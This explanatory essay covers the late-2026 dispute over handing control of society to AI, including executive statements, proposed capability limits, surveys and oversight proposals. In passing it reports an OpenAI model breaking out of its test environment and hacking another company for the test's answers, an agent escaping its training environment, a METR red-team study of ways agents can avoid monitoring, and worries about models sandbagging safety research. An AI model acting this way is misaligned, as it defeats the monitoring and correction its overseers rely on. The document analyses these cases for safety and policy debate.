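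Lindsey's update also describes the limits of interpretability. Explaining neural networks completely had proved difficult, so the team shifted to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text was going better, and Anthropic already used monitors based on such tools. However, the team did not consider them reliable enough to be a primary defense. A tool that sometimes catches a bad plan is useful to a company that can retrain the model the next day, but a permanent grant of power would require certifying that the model has no bad plans, which such a tool cannot do.

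OpenAI's experience shows that tests can catch problems that training does not reliably prevent. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October 2026, after the model fell short of the company's alignment standards. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), from the evaluation group METR, describes several ways two researchers found for an agent to avoid monitoring. When they began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards. It now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026).

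One participant in the discussion of *AI 2040* argued that AI had turned out better aligned than people expected, since systems that program about as well as the best humans, or better, had caused almost no harm beyond a small rise in cybercrime. Kokotajlo, who thinks a loss of control is more likely than not if the race continues, cites an OpenAI model that used unknown software flaws to break out of its test environment and then hacked another company to look for the test's answers. Both examples involve systems that people can still switch off, so they are weak evidence of how a system would act once people could not.

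The plans also rely on AI systems to do much of the alignment research. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #194* in November that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. If the model lacks the skill, developers can measure the shortfall and wait for a better model. If a model can do the work but holds back, people cannot trust its research to show whether its successor is aligned, and they would need another way to check before handing over any control.

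## The dispute over handing control to AI, October to December 2026

Researchers cannot yet show that an AI system is aligned well enough to rule a society. Even if they could, people would still have to decide whether to let it. Essayists, AI researchers and company executives argued over that decision from October to December 2026, and by the end of November the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both said they opposed a handover. Critics doubted that either company's plans matched what its head had said.

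### The state as a service provider

Scott Alexander, whose October essay listed five forms of AI rule, regards the state as a service provider. He thinks government services, like those of companies, should be automated once software can provide them better. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes him as writing that he would even let a godlike AI choose a direction "for itself and for humanity", provided that people had determined "to our own satisfaction" that it was fully aligned.

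The argument depends mostly on that condition, and Teslo doubts that anyone could ever determine whether it had been met. The wording also makes the test whether people are convinced, so a system that could persuade almost anyone of almost anything might pass without being aligned.

The comparison with other services works for much of what a state does. A traveler loses nothing if software issues the same passport in a minute instead of six weeks. The comparison works less well for deciding what the state should provide. Suppose a city can afford a bus line or a clinic, but not both. Residents share one budget and have to decide together, whereas customers of a private company can each buy what they like or go elsewhere. An AI system that chose for the residents would take over the customers' role as well as the provider's.

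A defender of handover could fairly answer that in most cities officials choose the bus lines and residents hardly ever vote on them, and could add that an aligned system would know what residents want better than officials do. But residents can vote out officials whose choices they dislike, and nobody could vote out the AI in Alexander's last form of AI rule.

### Consent, and the people born afterward

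In an essay published on November 11, Ruxandra Teslo accepts, for the sake of argument, that the AI would look after people well, but says they would still be "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilization whose direction they no longer chose. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity would have consented to it.

A referendum might supply the consent, but only from people who could vote in it. If the whole world voted for a handover in 2040, everyone under 48 in 2070 would have been too young to vote or not yet born, and they would probably be the majority. Citizens of old democracies didn't vote for their constitutions either, but they can amend them. Teslo's objection is therefore strongest against a handover that people cannot reverse, where it overlaps with the idea of freedom as non-domination. It is much weaker against an AI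 president who faces re-election.

It is also weaker for people living under a dictatorship. They have little self-determination to lose, and a benevolent AI might make them safer and richer. But they might get a better ruler after the dictator dies, and a permanent AI government would take away that chance.

Teslo also worries about daily life. She writes that people who build AI mostly take the end of human labor for granted and have no satisfying account of how people would stay useful to one another. Nobody has much evidence on this. Retired people and children are not miserable for lack of paid work, though both live among people who have jobs.

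Some developers accept a future they do not want, and an employee of a large AI company explained to her why he did. He would have preferred a different outcome to permanent rule by a hopefully benevolent AI. But he thought that people could no longer stop superintelligence, he saw no alternative for humanity once it arrived, and he feared extinction more than AI rule.

### Whether a handover is inevitable

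Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI and a former White House adviser on AI, called this attitude the "silent consensus" in a lecture at Harvard in October. He said people in the industry share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. He told the audience that he despised the consensus, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Ball published a written version, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), on November 18, noting that the views were his own and not necessarily OpenAI's.

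Ball's evidence comes from the labor market. He argued that a believer in the consensus five or ten years ago, if told about today's AI systems, would probably have predicted far more unemployment and a far greater loss of human influence than has occurred. American unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, which fits his point about jobs. But Ball is guessing what other people would have predicted. Employment is also a poor measure of who makes decisions, because a firm can keep all of its staff while they approve whatever its software proposes.

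He conceded that he might be wrong. He said that if companies run by AI alone begin to outcompete those run by people, society might have to give up many basic principles of liberalism. Gwern Branwen had expected the same kind of competition to remove the person who approves each trade. Anyone could test the argument about inevitability by watching whether companies run by AI alone take customers from their human rivals.

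In a post that Mowshowitz reprinted, an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" argued that a handoff to AI is inevitable. He wrote that it is easy to oppose a handoff in principle, but organizations end up hastening it and giving more of themselves to it, whatever their original goal. Teslo has said that some developers in San Francisco would like an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own.

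If so, "inevitable" means only that no company can stop alone. One government, or several acting together, might stop them all at once. In an open letter in July, *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,134 employees of AI companies asked for something close to this. They wanted the American government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signers presumably did not think the outcome was fixed.

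### Being against a handover without having another plan

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz opposes a handover but regards opposing it as the easy part. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz (2026) argued that very strong forces will push toward a handover, and that once superintelligence exists, every known alternative looks worse in some way. He thinks most AI companies know that a handover is unwanted but have nothing better to propose. In his view, they talk about democracy and hope that somebody, perhaps a wiser AI, will work out the rest.

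Keeping people in charge might be unstable. Suppose ten countries each have an aligned superintelligence, and all promise that people will make the important decisions. If one country then lets its system run its economy and army directly, it acts in seconds while the others take weeks, so they must copy it or fall behind. Anyone enforcing the promise would need to be stronger than any of the ten systems. The enforcer would therefore be either a small group of people with their own superintelligence or another AI, and opponents of a handover want to avoid both.

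The computer scientist Boaz Barak has tried to describe a stable alternative in which people stay in control by using AI to monitor AI. Aligned systems would also have to stay ahead of misaligned ones, so that none of the latter became strong enough to endanger the world. Mowshowitz called Barak's post excellent of its type but saw two problems: Barak himself expects people to lose control quickly on the present path, and his plan depends on capping the speed of AI progress, though he has no good method for choosing or enforcing the cap.

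Mowshowitz himself proposes not building superintelligence, and his proposal has to pass the same test. A ban gives every country a reason to cheat, since the first to break it might gain an enormous advantage. The AI Futures Project thinks people can slow superintelligence but cannot prevent it. A decent reply is that a ban is easier to enforce before superintelligence exists, because inspectors have to catch people building large data centers, which are hard to hide, whereas afterward they would have to police systems that outthink them. This holds only as long as superintelligence needs large data centers.

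### OpenAI's proposed limits

On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, outlined a limit on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they wrote that AI should "maximize human empowerment", and gave this as a reason both to keep building AI and to set that limit. They added that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than do so at the price of people no longer deciding their own future.

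Their reasoning differs from most of the handover debate, which focuses on alignment. In a passage quoted in Faisal's *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (2026), they wrote that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Rost similarly argues that people can't oversee a system far more capable than they are, even if its goals are good. Their reasoning also directly answers Alexander, who would hand over control once he was satisfied that the system was aligned.

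The proposal's first principle is that AI companies would agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people, and these limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The second is that a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each new threshold. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

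OpenAI favors measuring progress by perplexity, as its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a week earlier. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. It is calculated from the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. If those probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8 for a four-word sentence, their product is 1/256. The fourth root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is its inverse, 4. On average, the model was as unsure as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words.

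The score has one clear advantage over most tests of AI ability, which is that a company cannot flatter its model by picking convenient tasks. It suits the purpose less well in other respects:

- **People are already behind.** Shlegeris and colleagues, in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (2022), found that people predicted text less well than even small models of that time. Perplexity can rank models against one another, but it says little about how far a model exceeds people at running a ministry.
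- **Later training changes what a model can do.** OpenAI published scores for its base models, meaning models that have learned to predict text but have not yet had the further training that turns them into agents. Two agents built on the same base model could differ a great deal in what they can do.
- **A limit rewards a bad score.** Companies normally want their models to look capable. Under a limit, a company close to the threshold would want its model to look weaker, so someone else would have to do the measuring.

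Constantin pointed out that Altman and Brockman named no first limit, no one to check that companies keep to it, and no penalty for breaking it. They wrote that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. In a short comment on the essay, also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

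That description is fair to the first principle as it stands, but too harsh for the second, because a duty to prove safeguards could stop a company even if nobody had set a number. The limit could also rise with each new model. People with AI assistants are more capable than people without them, so if the rule counts that as growth in human ability, each model would help to justify the next.

OpenAI can point to one pause that put it at a competitive disadvantage. In September, it temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models after an AI agent broke out of its closed training environment. The company gives that disadvantage as a reason for shared rules. The pause is evidence that OpenAI will stop after an incident, but a limit on superintelligence would require it to stop even when nothing had gone wrong.

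### Amodei's answer to the view attributed to Anthropic

Five days before the OpenAI essay, Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that many people at Anthropic think superintelligent systems should take over some of humanity's decisions, and that top AI executives objected to this idea. Critics said this would lead toward forfeiting free will. Mills relied on unnamed sources, and Mowshowitz commented that the position attributed to "top AI executives" was largely a line that often comes from OpenAI, an Anthropic competitor. He also thought the charge was uncharitable, since anyone who uses a coding agent already lets an AI make some decisions.

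Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he called it absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that society should never give up legitimacy or self-determination in exchange for efficiency or security. He added that the argument against autocracy applies word for word to government by AI. Taken at face value, his reply fundamentally rejects the position of Alexander, who would accept AI rule for the sake of better results.

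Amodei then distinguished AI that governs society from AI that automates particular tasks, such as driving, designing cancer drugs or writing software from start to finish. He supports much of this automation, with reservations. AI that builds its own successors might advance faster than people can control it, so society may need to limit that process, and perhaps should delay some uses of AI to give workers time to adapt. People might also want to keep doing some things themselves, even where AI does them better, to preserve their understanding of what matters, according to a report by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网).

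Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks is easy to apply to work on cancer drugs but much harder to apply inside a government, where deciding who receives a benefit is both a task and an exercise of power over the applicant. Australia's Robodebt scheme automated a task, the calculation of debts, and in doing so made unlawful demands on hundreds of thousands of people. A legislature that adopted the distinction would still have to decide case by case which of its offices' work counts as governing.

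Amodei accused rival executives of speaking in slogans. He wrote that they talk about human control and call AI a mere tool, yet sell products that automate tasks in much the same way as Anthropic's, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO怒斥“让AI接管人类意志”说法荒谬，顺手讽刺同行全在演戏* (2026). Those rivals include Alexandr Wang of Meta, who had written that nobody should accept a handover of society to AI and that he found it hard to imagine people controlling unrestrained self-improvement. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with Amodei, according to Constantin's *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (2026).

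### Reasons to doubt the denial

*Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) argues that support for a handover can reasonably be inferred from Amodei's own essays, and that statements by other Anthropic leaders are much more explicit. Williams adds that handoverism is mainstream in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and that the movement has strongly influenced Anthropic.

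Statements by Amodei's colleagues are good evidence about Anthropic and bear on what it might do under another chief executive or under pressure. They are weaker evidence about Amodei, who can disagree with the people around him. Mowshowitz found Amodei's reply consistent with his other public statements. The closest thing to an exception was a slide from 2023, which Mowshowitz doubted had gone through full corporate approval. However, The Straits Times observed in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks on the subject, so his critics could keep quoting them.

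A slide on Anthropic's product vision, several years old, came out during a lawsuit and described the company's vision for a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". A company document is stronger evidence than an anonymous source, but the phrase is hard to interpret. "In a box" implies that somebody has confined the AI, and the slide doesn't make clear whether the AI or whoever confined it would rule.

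The journalist Garrison Lovely objected on different grounds. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, accepted that Amodei talks constantly about democracy and asked when it would begin. Nobody voted to build a technology meant to replace human labor, and a legitimate process would start with whether to build it. Lovely collected what Amodei has offered so far:

- In February, Amodei suggested that representative governments might have input into the document that sets out Claude's values, but said he would not do this today because legislation is so slow.
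- In September, he told CBS that a combination of democratic governments might share in governing the technology, and that this would be "the work of years".
- He has also written that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as next year.

In these statements, the technology arrives before the democratic control that is supposed to govern it. Amodei's later proposals partly address this. In November he called for a law that would let the American government block risky training, which would give elected officials a veto. His critics may still object, because the veto would apply to particular training runs and companies would still decide whether to try to build superintelligence. Lovely's objection applies equally to OpenAI, which says in its essay that society should choose the limits and that it is imperative to keep building smarter AI.

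### What surveys measure

Much of this dispute depends on how many people in AI favor a handover. Teslo estimated that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community does, with a higher share inside AI companies, and Williams repeated the figure. The estimate is an impression from conversations, not a survey result. Even if Teslo had asked 40 randomly chosen researchers and 14 had said yes, the margin of error around that 35 percent would be about 15 percentage points either way. The true uncertainty is larger because the people she happened to meet in San Francisco are not a random sample.

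*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), the largest survey of AI researchers, covered 2,778 people who had published at leading conferences. Their median estimate was a 10 percent chance that humans would fail to control advanced AI and suffer extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The question concerned an accidental loss of control, so the answers don't show whether respondents would favor or oppose deliberately handing control to an aligned system.

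Public answers depend heavily on what pollsters ask. Williams calls handover extremely unpopular, and an October 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute gives some support to this. Of 2,000 American adults, 64 percent said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 percent favored fast development without regulation. The institute campaigns for limits on AI, and it asked about building the technology, not about letting it govern.

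Opponents of a handover get less support from *European Tech Insights 2021*, for which researchers at IE University in Spain asked people whether they would reduce the number of members of their national parliament and give those seats to an algorithm. In Europe, 51 percent said yes, as did about three quarters of Chinese respondents, while 60 percent of Americans were opposed. The survey came out before most people had used a chatbot, and many answers probably reflected a low opinion of politicians. Even so, it is one of the few polls to address machine government directly, and it does not show overwhelming rejection.

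Anthropic's polling, published in October 2026 as *The AI expectations gap*, may explain why the two groups fail to address each other's arguments. Of the Anthropic employees who responded, 91 percent expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of American adults. Employees and the public largely agreed about what AI could already do. A handover to superintelligence therefore seems remote to most of the public, while the people building it think the question may come up within a few years.

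### How much of the research AI systems lead

Some control over research inside AI companies has already moved to AI. 凤凰网 and The Straits Times reported figures showing that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged into its software as of June 2026, and over 90 percent of the company's code in September. If the two figures measure the same thing, the human share roughly halved in about three months.

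A researcher who chooses an experiment, has Claude program it and then interprets the result still makes the important decisions. Anthropic's estimate that Claude led about a quarter of its research and development work in August is therefore better evidence of AI control than the amount of code Claude writes. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, so AI helped judge how much of the work AI was leading. No comparable figure from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta has entered the debate, and a company that defined "leading" more strictly would report a lower share for the same work.

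These numbers matter because both companies have proposed limits in this area. Amodei wants limits on AI that improves itself. Anthropic said in early November that it would not be safe for Claude to build the next frontier model on its own without substantial human oversight and understanding. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. OpenAI wants its first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor its models. To tell whether a company has passed such a limit, outsiders need to know how much of the work its AI systems do and how closely people check it.

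Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, has warned about the risks of a handoff inside AI companies. According to Mowshowitz's summary, it wants the government to quickly get a much better view of the situation through reports on how much of the research cycle companies have automated. This demand is modest compared with a ban or a treaty. People on every side of the handover dispute could support it, since those who favor deferring to AI systems need to know when the systems are ready, and opponents need to know how much time is left to prevent it.

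A report would be useful only if companies counted the same way. Suppose one company says that AI led 60 percent of its projects and another says 20. The first may have automated more, or it may count every project for which an agent wrote the plan. Regulators could ask for narrower facts, such as how many experiments started without a person's approval, or what share of AI-written changes to training code a person read before they took effect. Companies have also begun to give some outsiders access. In October Anthropic gave six employees of the evaluation group METR access like that of its own staff, and in November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo. Both companies can remove some confidential information before the outsiders publish.

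### What governments and the Pope have said

Political and religious leaders have mostly sided with human control, but their statements commit them to little. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

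The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement from the talks contained that agreement. Even a written agreement in those terms would have left room for argument, because an officer who has eight seconds to confirm a target chosen by software takes part in the decision but can hardly decide otherwise in practice.

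Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, to protecting the human person in the age of AI. He was more specific on October 30, when he told a group of AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight, and that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility (Catholic World News, *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*, 2026). The second point conflicts with proposals to hand over control by giving AI systems political rights. An encyclical carries religious authority for Catholics but has no legal force over governments or companies. The Pope seemed aware of this difficulty, since he also said that many of the ethical principles are already known and that the world needs institutions, especially international ones, to put them into practice.

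International bodies have not yet built any with that power. On November 9 six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. It sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States and China did not sign. Two weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks.

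The binding rules are narrower and mostly older. Article 22 of the GDPR protects people whom software has refused a loan or a benefit. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 1, 2027. None of these laws would stop a legislature from voting to give an AI system control of a river basin, or a company from letting its models design their successors.
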